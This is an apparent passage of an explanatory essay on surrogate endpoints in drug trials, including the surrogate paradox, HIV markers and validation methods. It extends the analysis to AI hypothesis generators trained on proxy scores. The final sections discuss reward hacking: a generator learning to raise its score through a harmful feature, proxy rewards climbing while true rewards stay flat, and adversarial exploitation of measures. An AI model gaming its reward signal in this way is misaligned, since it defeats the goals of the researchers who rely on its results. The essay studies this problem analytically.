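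Even when density predicts fractures correctly, it can't show a drug's effects outside the skeleton. Merck tested odanacatib in more than 16,000 women and found that it prevented fractures, but abandoned it because it raised the risk of stroke. A trial based on density might enroll only 500 to 1,000 patients. Suppose a drug raised the number of strokes from 10 to 13 per 1,000 women. With 400 women in each group, we would expect about four strokes on placebo and five on the drug, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. With 8,000 in each group, we would expect 80 and 104. FNIH's submission acknowledges this risk and suggests larger, longer safety studies, perhaps after approval, when many more women could already be taking the drug.

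## When a surrogate's direction can be trusted, and how that is tested

Doctors who rely on a surrogate that exaggerates a drug's benefit may still choose a useful drug, but if the surrogate gets the direction of the drug's effect wrong, they will choose a harmful one. In *Criteria for surrogate end points*, Chen, Geng and Jia (2007) used the term "surrogate paradox" for cases where a treatment improves the surrogate and improving the surrogate improves the outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. They showed that this can happen even when a surrogate meets strict formal criteria, including one that requires the treatment's whole effect on the outcome to pass through the surrogate.

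In 2013 the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele used a looser definition, in which better values of the surrogate only have to be associated with better outcomes. Such an association is closer to what doctors know before an outcomes trial. The looser definition clearly covers CAST, the trial of heart rhythm drugs, whereas to apply the stricter one we would first have to know whether extra heartbeats cause deaths.

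### Three sources of the paradox

VanderWeele proved that the paradox can occur only if at least one of three things is true.

| Source | What goes wrong | Nearest of the four failures |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | The treatment harms patients by a route that bypasses the surrogate | D |
| Confounding | Something that affects both the surrogate and the outcome makes the surrogate look more protective than it is | A, in part |
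| Lack of transitivity | The patients whose surrogate improves are not the ones who benefit from a better surrogate | None |

The table omits failures B and C because neither can turn a benefit into harm. Failure A involves confounding by the disease, but improving the surrogate in that case is useless rather than harmful. Confounding can produce the paradox without a harmful direct effect only if improving the surrogate does harm and the shared cause masks that harm. None of the four diagrams shows this situation.

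The epoetin trial may be an example. Fleming and Powers attribute its extra deaths and heart attacks to failure D, because the high dose increased the risk of blood clots. They are right if epoetin causes clots by some route other than the extra red cells. But a higher concentration of red cells thickens the blood. If that caused the clots, the harm went through the surrogate, and the harmful term in the earlier equation was b rather than g.

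### When everything passes through the surrogate

Lack of transitivity can reverse the direction even when the treatment has no direct effect on the outcome and there is no confounding. In this invented example, higher values of both the surrogate and the outcome are better, and the treatment affects the outcome only by changing the surrogate.

| | First half of patients | Second half | Average |
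|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment's effect on the surrogate | +2 | −1 | +0.5 |
| Change in outcome per unit of surrogate | −1 | +3 | +1 |
| Treatment's effect on the outcome | −2 | −3 | −2.5 |

Every patient gets worse, even though the treatment raises the surrogate by 0.5 on average and each unit increase in the surrogate improves the outcome by 1 on average. This happens because the treatment raises the surrogate in the half of patients harmed by higher values and lowers it in the half who benefit from them. Multiplying the two averages therefore wrongly predicts a benefit of 0.5.

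The earlier equation misses this because it assumes that b is the same for everyone. If b varies, the equation needs another term:

average effect on outcome = (average b) × (average effect on surrogate) + covariance + average g

The covariance is positive if the surrogate improves most in the patients who gain most from each unit of improvement, and negative if it improves most in those who gain least. In the example it is −3, which turns the expected +0.5 into −2.5. Fleming and DeMets drew each diagram as if its arrows applied equally to every patient, so their list does not include this term.

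The paradox can occur even if a higher surrogate helps everyone. Suppose the treatment raises the surrogate by 2 in half the patients, whose outcome improves by 0.5 per unit of the surrogate, and lowers it by 1 in the other half, whose outcome improves by 3 per unit. The average surrogate rises by 0.5, but the average outcome falls by 1. To rule this out from the signs of the effects alone, we would have to know that the treatment lowers nobody's surrogate and that a higher surrogate harms nobody.

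No well-known drug disaster clearly arose from a lack of transitivity. CAST is an unlikely example, because the surrogate, extra heartbeats, had improved in every patient before randomisation. Lack of transitivity could explain the deaths only if removing those beats were itself dangerous for many patients. Milder cases are probably common, since most drugs change a surrogate more in some patients than in others, and the benefit also varies between patients.

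A treatment can also harm some patients even when the surrogate correctly predicts the direction of its average effect. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (Ma, Yin and colleagues, 2017) gives a constructed example in which the treatment worsens nobody's surrogate, a better surrogate harms nobody, and Prentice's capture condition holds exactly. The treatment raises the share of patients with a good outcome by 3 percentage points, because 26.5% of patients do better than they would have without it and 23.5% do worse. The harm comes from the treatment's direct effects on the outcome, which nearly cancel across the population.

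Their medical example is warfarin, which prevents strokes in people with an irregular heartbeat but can cause fatal bleeding. A trial that counted only strokes would miss the bleeding deaths. Counting all deaths would include them, but if the drug saved more people than it killed, the result would still not show which patients it had harmed.

### Conditions that exclude the paradox

A treatment can't improve the surrogate and worsen the outcome on average if it has no harmful direct effect, nothing confounds the surrogate and the outcome, and transitivity holds. These conditions are hard to check because investigators randomise the treatment, not the surrogate. If treated patients do worse than untreated patients with the same surrogate reading, the treatment may have harmed them directly, or they may have been sicker to begin with and reached that reading only because of the treatment.

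Wu and colleagues proposed conditions in 2011 that avoid this problem by using only averages that a trial can measure. Write f(s,1) for the average outcome of treated patients whose surrogate reading is s, and f(s,0) for untreated patients with the same reading. Then the paradox can't occur if:

- **The treatment shifts the whole distribution of the surrogate upward.** For any cut-off, at least as large a share of treated patients as of untreated patients have a reading above it.
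- **Better readings go with better outcomes.** In at least one of the two groups, the average outcome never falls as s rises.
- **Treated patients do at least as well at the same reading.** For every s, f(s,1) is at least as high as f(s,0).

The proof splits the difference in average outcome between the groups into two parts. One part compares treated patients with untreated patients who have the same readings, and it can't be negative if f(s,1) is never below f(s,0). The other part asks how much better the untreated group would have done with the treated group's mix of readings. It can't be negative either, if that mix is higher and outcomes among untreated patients improve with the reading. (A similar split works if outcomes improve with the reading only among treated patients.)

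In the epoetin trial, hematocrit did not meet these conditions. The high dose raised hematocrit, and in both groups patients with a higher hematocrit were less likely to die. Yet the high dose did harm, so at some hematocrit levels, patients on the high dose must have done worse than patients on the standard dose. A doctor could not have learned this from the correlation within each group alone.

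All these conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a surrogate that breaks one may still give the right direction. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) proposes other criteria that also use only observed data. According to a later review, these criteria are almost necessary as well, so breaking them is a more serious warning.

The table compares what investigators can check in a completed trial that measured outcomes with what they can check in a new trial that measured only the surrogate.

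| Condition | Completed trial | New trial |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate shifts upward at every cut-off | Testable | Testable |
| Better readings go with better outcomes | Testable | Not testable |
| Treated patients do as well at the same reading | Testable | Not testable |
| No harmful direct effect | Only with assumptions about confounding | Not testable |
| No confounding | Not fully testable | Not testable |
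| Transitivity | Not fully testable | Not testable |

Investigators can test most of the conditions only after a trial is complete, when they can see directly whether the treatment helped and no longer need the conditions. Hsiao, Tian and Parast (2025), in *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox*, point out that passing the tests in one trial protects patients in the next only if the relation between surrogate and outcome stays the same.

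The condition that a new trial can check, an upward shift in the surrogate's distribution, can hold even when treatment lowers the surrogate in some patients. Suppose that without treatment half the patients have a reading of 0 and half have a reading of 1, and that treatment raises the first half to 2 and lowers the second half to 0. The readings would be 0 and 1 in the untreated group and 0 and 2 in the treated group, so the distribution would appear to have shifted upward. Nobody could tell from these readings that treatment had lowered half of them, because each patient is either treated or untreated.

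### Patient-level and trial-level evidence

In 2009 the statisticians Marshall Joffe and Tom Greene divided the methods for judging surrogates into two approaches. The causal-effects approach estimates the treatment's effect on the surrogate and the surrogate's effect on the outcome, then combines them. It includes Prentice's criteria and methods that estimate the share of a benefit that passes through the surrogate. The causal-association approach compares many trials or groups of patients to see whether larger effects on the surrogate go with larger effects on the outcome. The SABRE analyses of bone density used this second approach.

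The causal-effects approach can use a single trial, but it depends on assumptions about confounding that the trial can't verify. It also works poorly when a drug greatly improves the surrogate but does nothing for patients. Such a result is strong evidence against the surrogate, but there is no benefit to divide into the part that came through the surrogate and the part that didn't.

The causal-association approach uses those trials fully, and randomisation protects each estimate from confounding. The approach doesn't require the surrogate to cause the outcome. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* includes a diagram in which a treatment affects the surrogate and survival by separate routes. If a family of drugs always affected both to the same degree, the surrogate would predict survival well for that family. The prediction would fail for a drug that affected only the surrogate, and the earlier trials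 would not have revealed the problem.

A surrogate can correlate strongly with an outcome among patients even when treatment effects on the two are uncorrelated across trials. Suppose that in every group of every trial, survival in years rises in a perfectly straight line with a blood reading, because healthier people have higher readings and live longer. Four drugs raise the reading by 5, 10, 15 and 20 points, and change average survival by +0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and +0.5 years. The correlation between these two effects across the four drugs is zero, so the size of a drug's effect on the reading does not predict whether it lengthens life.

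Researchers can use an association across trials to estimate a new drug's probability of harm. In the example from the first section, each 10-point fall in the surrogate was supposed to prevent 5 deaths per 1,000 patients. Suppose this is true on average, but direct effects vary between drugs with a standard deviation of 3 deaths per 1,000. A new drug that produces a 10-point fall then has about a 5% chance of increasing deaths, and one that produces a 4-point fall has about a 25% chance. A large effect on the surrogate therefore makes it less likely to be wrong about the direction of the drug's effect on deaths, provided that the new drug's direct effect resembles those of the old ones.

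### CD4 counts in HIV

CD4 counts were an obvious surrogate in early HIV trials, because people with few CD4 cells develop the infections and cancers that define AIDS.

Fleming and DeMets tested the surrogate against 16 randomised trials that had also measured progression to AIDS or death.

| | CD4 count improved significantly | CD4 count did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment had a clinical benefit | 7 | 1 | 8 |
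| Treatment had no clinical benefit | 6 | 2 | 8 |

The count improved with seven of the eight treatments that worked, but also with six of the eight that did not. Before looking at the count, a regulator would have given any of these treatments a 50% chance of having worked. Learning that the count had improved would have raised this to only 54% (7 of 13). The small difference between seven and six could easily be due to chance.

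Sixteen trials are too few to establish the exact error rate, and some of the eight that found no clinical benefit may have been too small to detect one. A yes-or-no tally also ignores how much the count rose. But these limits don't justify using the count as a substitute for outcomes, because regulators needed evidence that it could distinguish useful drugs from useless ones, and the tally provided almost none.

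Concorde, a British, Irish and French trial published in 1994, was one of the clearest cases of a surrogate failing. The investigators randomly assigned 1,749 people who had HIV but no symptoms to take zidovudine, the first HIV drug, either immediately or only once they became ill. Immediate treatment kept the CD4 count about 30 cells per cubic millimetre higher. After three years, 92% of the immediate group and 94% of the deferred group were alive, a difference that could be due to chance, and about 18% of each group had developed AIDS or died. The damage probably continued despite the higher CD4 count because zidovudine alone suppressed the virus only partly, and only until resistance developed.

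### Interleukin-2 and the meaning of a higher count

Better drug combinations later suppressed the virus for years, and patients' CD4 counts and survival both improved greatly. It seemed reasonable to raise the count further with interleukin-2, an immune signalling protein. According to *Questions and Answers The ESPRIT and SILCAAT HIV Treatment Clinical Studies* (2009), earlier studies had shown that adding interleukin-2 to HIV drugs raised the count much more than the drugs alone, and the larger trial, ESPRIT, tested the hypothesis that the combination would also prevent more infections and deaths.

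| | ESPRIT | SILCAAT |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 4,111 | 1,695 |
| CD4 count at entry, cells per cubic millimetre | 300 or more | 50–299 |
| Average gain over HIV drugs alone | 159 | 53 |
| Hazard ratio for serious AIDS-related illness or death (95% interval) | 0.94 (0.75–1.16) | 0.91 (0.70–1.18) |

The CD4 gain in ESPRIT was about five times the gain in Concorde, and it lasted for years. Neither trial found a clinical benefit over seven to eight years of follow-up, although the confidence intervals do not rule out a modest one. Jefferys (2009), in *The end of the line for IL-2*, concludes that the extra CD4 cells produced by interleukin-2 add nothing to the benefit of suppressing the virus.

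As with bone formed on fluoride, the same CD4 count can mean different things depending on how a drug produced it. When HIV drugs raise the count by stopping the virus, they also reduce inflammation and damage to the rest of the immune system. Interleukin-2 adds cells that may not fight infections as well. It may also have done harm that offset a small benefit, since life-threatening events were 23% more common with it in ESPRIT.

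The trials also suggest a mild lack of transitivity. Interleukin-2 added three times as many CD4 cells in ESPRIT, where participants started with higher counts and so probably benefited less from each additional cell. If the same pattern held between patients within each trial, the average gain in CD4 cells would overstate the treatment's benefit, but the pattern alone would not make the treatment harmful.

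### Why viral load worked better

Viral load, the amount of HIV genetic material in a millilitre of blood, replaced the CD4 count as the main surrogate in the late 1990s. The FDA came to accept lasting suppression of the virus as enough for full approval of HIV drugs, so companies no longer had to wait to see whether patients developed AIDS or died.

Viral load has worked well as a surrogate because the virus drives both the loss of CD4 cells and the other damage to the immune system, and HIV drugs work by stopping the virus from multiplying. Viral load therefore measures the disease process close to where the drugs act, before the process splits into several pathways, and so fits the ideal diagram more closely than the CD4 count does. Judging interleukin-2 by viral load would also have led to the right conclusion, since interleukin-2 raises the CD4 count without suppressing the virus.

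The statistical evidence was less clear than the causal argument. In a pooled analysis published in 2000, the HIV Surrogate Marker Collaborative Group concluded that short-term changes in viral load and CD4 count were imperfect surrogates, because treatments with similar effects on the markers could have different effects on AIDS and death. Most of those trials tested older drugs that reduced the virus only partly, which is a much smaller and less durable change than a fall to undetectable levels that lasts for years.

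Viral load can't be used to detect harm unrelated to the virus. Several studies have linked abacavir, an effective HIV drug, to heart attacks, a risk that doctors could not have predicted from how well it suppresses HIV.

### How much surrogate-based trials overstate benefit

Few diseases have as many trials for testing a surrogate as HIV does. In 2024 Joshua Wallach, Joseph Ross and colleagues examined 37 surrogates that the FDA lists for chronic diseases other than cancer. They found no published meta-analysis relating the surrogate to clinical outcomes for 22 of the 37. Wallach told Regulatory Focus, a publication on drug regulation, that there is no gold standard for validating a surrogate, and Ross suggested that the FDA publish a summary of the evidence for each one.

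The earlier estimate of more than 40% for the overall exaggeration comes from a 2013 study by Ciani and colleagues. They compared 84 trials whose main endpoint was a surrogate with 101 trials whose main endpoint mattered directly to patients. After they adjusted for other differences between the trials, effects were larger in the surrogate trials, with a ratio of odds ratios of 1.46 (interval 1.05 to 2.04).

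A ratio of 1.46 can make a large difference to the apparent benefit. Suppose 20% of untreated patients have a bad outcome. A treatment with an odds ratio of 0.76 reduces this to about 16%. Dividing 0.76 by 1.46 gives an odds ratio of 0.52, which would reduce the 20% to about 11.5%. A doctor who took the surrogate result at face value would expect to help more than twice as many patients.

The comparison does not prove that 1.46 is the right correction for any particular drug. The interval around that figure runs from almost no exaggeration to a doubling. The two sets of trials also tested different treatments, and companies may choose surrogates for drugs that they expect to produce large changes. Finally, a drug can truly affect a surrogate more than it affects the outcome, in which case the trial is accurate and the mistake is to treat the two effects as equal.

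### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Comparing trials has its own bias because each trial only estimates the treatment's effects. *Bias in Meta-Analytic Modeling of Surrogate Endpoints in Cancer Screening Trials* (2025) shows by theory and simulation that the uncertainty in these estimates can make a surrogate look better than it is. One reason is that each trial estimates the effects on the surrogate and on the final outcome from the same patients. If the screened group happens to include fewer people with aggressive cancers, it will have fewer late-stage diagnoses and fewer deaths, even if screening does nothing.

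Correlated errors in the estimated effects on the surrogate and the outcome can create an association across trials even when the true effects are unrelated. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8 and vary as much as the true effects do, the trials will show a correlation of about 0.4. When the researchers reassessed ovarian cancer screening, they found that the completed trials provide little information about whether late-stage diagnoses can replace deaths as the endpoint. They recommend using ordinary regression across trials only when the individual estimates are precise.

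Laboratories can measure thousands of candidate surrogates at once, such as the activity of every gene in a blood sample, so some will appear to predict the outcome by chance. For each trial, *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (Hughes, Thiébaut and colleagues, 2026) calculates the probability that a randomly chosen treated patient has a better outcome than a randomly chosen untreated patient, and then the same probability for the surrogate. If these are 70% and 68%, the surrogate is off by 2 percentage points. The method averages this gap across trials, corrects for the number of candidates, and combines the best markers into a score that researchers should test on separate data.

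Hughes and colleagues also recommend a prediction interval for the gap in a new trial, alongside a confidence interval for the average gap. If a surrogate overestimates the benefit by 20 points in half the trials and underestimates it by 20 in the other half, its average gap is zero, but regulators should not rely on it for the next drug. Their main application used gene activity to predict the antibody response to flu vaccines. That response is itself a surrogate, so even a good score would not show that gene activity predicts cases of flu.

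Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers*, address the problem that no patient is both treated and untreated, so trial data are compatible with many patterns of individual benefit and harm. Their method considers a range of these patterns and scores the surrogate by how much of the variation in individual benefit it would explain in the worst of them. If the data allow the surrogate and the outcome to move in opposite directions in individual patients, the score shrinks toward zero. Because the score depends on the worst pattern, the method may also reject surrogates that work. So far they have illustrated it on an easy case, with the change in kidney function over 18 months as a surrogate for the change over two years.

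Hsiao and colleagues examine how far the relation between surrogate and outcome would have to shift in a new trial to reverse the treatment's effect. They start with the curve that links the two in an old trial, generate hundreds of altered versions of it, and apply each to the surrogate readings from the new trial. The "resilience probability" is the share of versions in which the treatment does harm, so a high value is bad despite the name.

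The researchers tested the method on two HIV trials that each compared three-drug with two-drug treatment. The outcome was viral load, and the cheaper surrogate was CD4 count. The resilience probability was 1.4%, with a standard error about as large. But this low estimate depends on how much the researchers allowed the curve to change. When they allowed much more change, the method no longer ruled out harm with the confidence they required. They can't tell from a single earlier trial how much change is realistic.

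Hsiao and Parast (2026), in *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience*, estimate the allowance from several past trials instead. This is an improvement because researchers previously had to guess it. If the curve differed widely between the past trials, the method generates more varied curves for the new trial. They applied it to schizophrenia trials. An earlier method, in *Surrogacy marker paradox measures in meta-analytic settings*, also used several trials but relied on stricter assumptions about how treatment effects vary between them.

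The estimate still assumes that the new trial differs from the old ones only as much as they differ from one another. That is plausible for another combination of HIV drugs. It would have been a poor assumption for interleukin-2, which doesn't raise the CD4 count by suppressing the virus, as those drugs do. The earlier trials might all have tested drugs that suppress the virus. Their curves could then have agreed closely, and the method would have given a low estimate of the risk for interleukin-2.

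## The same four failures when a hypothesis generator is rewarded for an intermediate signal

A hypothesis generator is an AI system that proposes scientific ideas or candidates, such as molecules that might become drugs. It can take years to learn whether a proposal was good, so researchers score each one with a quick, cheap experiment and pursue those that score well. They may also train the generator on the scores so that it makes more proposals like the high-scoring ones. The score is an intermediate signal for the downstream outcome the researchers want, such as a true finding, an effective drug or a method that works in practice.

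Rewarding a hypothesis generator for an intermediate signal is analogous to running a trial with a surrogate endpoint. The proposal corresponds to the treatment, the intermediate signal to the surrogate, and the downstream outcome to the clinical outcome. Fleming and DeMets's *Surrogate end points in clinical trials* is about drugs and patients, so the mapping is only an analogy. One mismatch is that a trial compares treated with untreated patients, whereas a generator's scores compare proposals with one another. A correlation between scores and outcomes across proposals is therefore more like a trial-level association, in which each drug is one data point, than a correlation among patients.

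Such systems already exist. In *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (Cutts, Coller and colleagues, 2026), AI agents designed about 1,000 short DNA strands per round to bind a chosen protein, and a laboratory test measured binding after each round. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), a system proposes ideas for training language models, and each idea's score is how well it performs when another program carries it out.

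### How a binding assay can mislead a generator

One example is a generator that proposes small molecules as drugs. Most drugs work by attaching to a particular protein, called the target. A binding assay measures how strongly a molecule attaches, often by detecting a change in light, and the generator gets a higher reward for stronger binding. The downstream outcome is whether patients get better without serious harm.

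In failure A, the molecule changes the assay reading but not the underlying process. *Target Engagement Assays in Early Drug Discovery* describes molecules that clump together and scatter light, and samples whose fluorescence or impurities register as binding. Such false signals are common even without AI. According to *A Collection of Useful Nuisance Compounds (CONS) for Interrogation of Bioassay Integrity*, compounds that can't usefully be developed typically dominate the hits from a screen. A generator trained on such hits would learn to make more of them. In one of Cutts and colleagues' rounds, 72 of 89 apparent binders to the muscle protein myoglobin also stuck to other proteins, and nearly all of these shared one sticky folded shape. A predictive model trained on uncorrected results learned to favor the sequences that produce that shape.

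In these cases binding matters, but the assay has not measured it properly. HDL cholesterol was a different kind of failure A, because tests measured it well enough but raising it did not help. The equivalent for a generator would be proposing a molecule that truly binds to a target with no role in the disease.

Failure B occurs when binding improves but something else decides the result. The disease may have a parallel route that bypasses the target, as Alzheimer's disease may bypass amyloid. Poor absorption is not a disease pathway, but it has the same effect, because stronger binding does little for the patient if little of the drug reaches the target. In the earlier equation, b is small in both cases. Companies looking for antibiotics met this problem when they screened large collections of compounds for binding to proteins that bacteria need. *The Concept of an Ideal Antibiotic* (Gajdács,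 2019) reports that this method produced hardly any drugs in current use, mainly because most of the promising compounds could not get through the bacterial cell wall.

Better binding is also easier to find than one might expect. For *Development of a random background to understand ligand optimization*, Xu, Mailhot and colleagues (2026) made 257 variants of 18 molecules by changing one atom or adding one small group at a time, without trying to improve the molecules. Potency rose at least tenfold in 11.3% of the variants. But the variants typically did worse in laboratory tests of properties such as absorption and breakdown by the liver. In some cases, the gain in potency more than made up for this in animals. Rewarding a generator only for binding would not steer it toward those cases.

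Prontosil, an early antibacterial drug, illustrates failure C, a real benefit that the test misses. *The Discovery of Penicillin* recounts that Prontosil cured infected animals but did nothing to bacteria in a test tube. A test-tube assay would therefore have scored it zero. French scientists explained the difference in 1935 by showing that the body converts Prontosil into sulfanilamide, the active drug.

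Training makes this kind of error worse, because a generator that gets no reward for a type of proposal learns to stop making it. Suppose that 10% of a generator's proposals would work by a route the assay can't detect, and that each round of training halves their share. After five rounds, they make up about one proposal in 320. A company that misjudges Prontosil loses one drug, but a generator trained this way almost stops proposing drugs of that kind. Something similar could happen in AI research. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes giving zero reward to any idea whose code fails to run, however good the idea may be.

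In failure D, the feature that improves binding also causes harm. The feature most often suspected is greasiness, which chemists call lipophilicity. A greasy molecule is less stable in water, so it binds more readily to proteins, including unintended ones. *Novel Computational Approach to Predict Off-Target Interactions for Small Molecules* cites a Pfizer study of 75,000 compounds in which greasier molecules acted on more targets, and another of 245 compounds in which less polar molecules had more toxic effects. *Drug Promiscuity in PDB* lists nine studies of drugs that bind many targets. Seven linked this behaviour to greasiness, but one called the link an artefact.

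Binding can also improve for reasons other than greasiness. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, every variant whose potency rose more than tenfold gained more potency than its added greasiness would explain. A generator could therefore raise its score by improving the molecule's fit to the target or by making it greasier, and the assay alone would not show which it had done.

Drug candidates that enter clinical trials have already passed many laboratory and animal tests, yet about 91% of them failed in the 2000s and 2010s, according to *Need for NAMs*, a review that argues for alternatives to animal testing. The main reasons were too little benefit, safety problems, and poor absorption or handling by the body, the results that failures A, B and D would produce. The figure doesn't include compounds lost to failure C, because companies had dropped them before the trials.

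### A model of what selection adds

Researchers who pick a proposal because it has the highest score face a further problem, which an illustrative model can show. Write s for the signal and t for the downstream outcome:

s = c + e

t = c − 2e

In this example, which uses invented numbers, c is how well a molecule fits the target, and e is how greasy it is compared with an average molecule. A better fit raises the score and the outcome equally. One unit of greasiness also raises binding by one unit, which by itself would help the patient by one unit, but it causes three units of toxicity, for a net loss of two. The outcome is therefore t = s − 3e. In the earlier equation, b is 1 and the direct effect g is −3e, so this is a model of failure D.

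Before training, suppose that c and e are independent and normally distributed with an average of zero, and that their standard deviations are 1 and 0.5. The researchers generate 100 proposals and keep the one with the highest score. Its expected outcome follows in four steps:

1. The variance of s is 1² + 0.5² = 1.25, so its standard deviation is 1.118.
2. The covariance of s and t is 1² − 2 × 0.5² = 0.5. Each extra point of score therefore predicts 0.5 ÷ 1.25 = 0.4 points of outcome.
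3. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the top score is about 2.51 × 1.118 = 2.80.
4. The expected outcome is 0.4 × 2.80, or about +1.1.

A proposal chosen at random has an expected outcome of zero, so selecting by score works, even though the score rewards a harmful feature.

Now suppose the generator learns to vary greasiness as much as fit, so that e also has a standard deviation of 1. The variance of s becomes 2, and the covariance becomes 1 − 2 = −1. Each extra point of score now predicts an outcome half a point lower. The top score rises to 2.51 × 1.414 = 3.55, and its expected outcome is −0.5 × 3.55, or about −1.8.

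The table adds an intermediate case and shows what happens with fewer or more proposals.

| Standard deviation of e | Correlation of s and t | Top score of 100 | Outcome, best of 10 | Outcome, best of 100 | Outcome, best of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.32 | 2.80 | +0.7 | +1.1 | +1.7 |
| 0.71 | 0 | 3.07 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.32 | 3.55 | −1.1 | −1.8 | −2.7 |

The causal effects of a unit of fit or greasiness on the score and the outcome are the same in every row, and only the mix of proposals differs. Researchers who watched the score would see steady progress, from 2.80 to 3.55. Even researchers who had measured the relation between score and outcome before training, and counted each point of score as 0.4 points of outcome, would expect an outcome of +1.4 from the trained generator and get −1.8. Screening more proposals would make the result worse.

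A generator would learn to vary e because the score rewards a unit of greasiness as much as a unit of fit, and adding a greasy group to a molecule is usually easier than finding a better fit. Training could also raise the average greasiness without changing its spread. Each unit of greasiness lowers the outcome by two points, so an average increase of 0.56 would cancel the original +1.1. Rewards also diverge from goals in this way in practice. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), an experiment with legal reasoning models, the reward used for training climbed from −0.5 to +1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero.

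The model is consistent with earlier work on drug screening. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, also used normal distributions to study selection by an imperfect test, and found that raising the correlation between the test and the clinical result by 0.1 often improves decisions more than screening ten times as many candidates. In their model, the correlation stays the same however many candidates a company screens, but training a generator can change it, which makes the quality of the test matter even more.

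Heavy selection can still help. In the simulated drug programmes of *DrugGym*, using a noisy model to score 20 molecules for every one tested raised the success rate from 7% to 73% on a budget of 200 tested molecules. This resembles the top row of the table, where an imperfect score still points in the right direction and more selection brings more benefit.

### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. People now usually state Goodhart's law as "when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure." The correlation in the model falls in this way from +0.32 to −0.32 once researchers train the generator on the score.

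In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which over-optimizing the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. The middle row of the table is a weak case and the bottom row is a strong one. The bottom row also meets the formal definition of the strong form in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (2025), under which the expected value of the goal falls as the minimum acceptable score rises.

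El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the result depends heavily on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal, which is how often the two differ by a very large amount. In a crude version of the model, 99% of proposals have e = 0 and 1% have e = 5. The standard deviation of e is again about 0.5, and the correlation between score and outcome is again +0.32. But about 63% of batches of 100 contain at least one proposal with e = 5, and such a proposal almost always gets the highest score. The expected outcome of the top-scoring proposal is about −5, compared with +1.1 when e was normally distributed. Researchers therefore can't infer much about the top-scoring proposal from a correlation measured across all proposals, unless they also know how rare and how large the worst discrepancies are.

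*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides the law into four variants. Only one closely matches a failure described by Fleming and DeMets.

| Variant | What happens | Nearest failure |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing the highest score also selects for error in the score | B, in part |
| Extremal | Very high scores lie outside the range in which the relation held | None |
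| Causal | Someone changes the measure by a route that does not change the goal | A |
| Adversarial | An agent with different goals exploits the measure | None |

Causal Goodhart and failure A describe the same mistake. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from AI training. If informative answers tend to be both long and good, a model rewarded for length will write longer answers that are no better. Manheim and Garrabrant also distinguish setting the measure directly from interfering with a step between the goal and the measure. Altering the recorded result of a binding assay would set the measure directly. A compound that glows interferes with a step between binding and the recorded result, because it changes the light that reaches the detector.

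The match between failure B and the regressional variant is looser. Manheim and Garrabrant consider a goal with several causes, only some of which the measure reflects, and treat the missing causes mainly as extra noise. Noise makes the best score an overestimate, but the highest-scoring proposal is still the best choice. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest variant to beat, because Bayesian statistics can correct the estimate. The model makes such a correction by multiplying the score by 0.4, but the correction fails once the generator changes.

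None of the diagrams for the four failures shows extremal Goodhart, because an arrow from surrogate to outcome does not show that the effect may change at high levels of the surrogate. Epoetin may be a medical example, if the clots it caused came from too high a concentration of red cells.

Neither failure C nor failure D has its own variant of Goodhart's law. The law concerns proposals that score high but turn out to be worth little, so it does not cover good proposals that score low. Manheim and Garrabrant allow that trying to raise a measure can do harm, but they do not single out the case in which one feature raises the measure and damages the goal through a separate mechanism.

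It is debatable whether a trained generator is an adversary, since it need not have any goal beyond the score. The closest description is what Manheim and Garrabrant call a cobra effect, after the story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones. In a cobra effect, an agent rewarded for a measure finds and changes a cause of that measure that had hardly varied before. Greasiness is such a cause in the model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* left out adversarial behaviour because the models of 2022 were too weak for it, and warned that its results might not hold for stronger ones. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* argues that the "adversarial" category is too broad and that Goodhart's original law was not about regressional effects.

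Garrabrant proposed the four variants in an earlier post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, which also suggests remedies. One remedy for extremal Goodhart is to choose at random among the high-scoring options instead of taking the highest. In the version of the model with rare, very greasy molecules, picking at random from the ten highest-scoring of 100 raises the expected outcome from about −5 to +0.6. When the generator has learned to vary greasiness widely, doing so raises the expected outcome only from −1.8 to −1.2, because the whole group of high scorers is too greasy.

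### Where the analogy breaks down

A generator trained on its scores changes with every round, so evidence from last month's proposals may not apply to this month's. Single drugs do not adapt to their surrogates in this way. Flecainide had the same chemistry throughout CAST, however well it suppressed extra heartbeats. The difference is smaller for drug companies. A company that keeps the molecules with the largest effect on a surrogate and makes more like them also selects for whatever else moves the surrogate, but over years rather than days.

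However, researchers can re-validate a generator's signal much more cheaply and often than doctors can re-validate a surrogate. The SABRE team needed about twelve years to establish bone density as a surrogate, while a round of Cutts and colleagues' experiment took about ten days and cost about $3 per candidate. Cutts and colleagues also retested eight of the DNA strands one at a time, and the results had a correlation of 0.90 with the original scores. *Debate as Reward* (2026) describes checking an AI judge that scores research ideas against 177 cases annotated by experts.

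In the illustrative model, about 20 randomly chosen proposals with known outcomes would usually reveal that a correlation had changed from +0.32 to −0.32. The proposals must be random because the top scorers are too alike to show the relation clearly.

But re-validation requires known outcomes. Cutts and colleagues checked one measurement of binding against another, which protects against some forms of failure A but can't show whether a DNA strand would be useful. A drug's effect on patients takes just as long to measure when an AI system proposed the drug. Frequent re-validation is therefore most valuable where the downstream outcome is quick to observe, and in drug discovery it usually covers only the next step.

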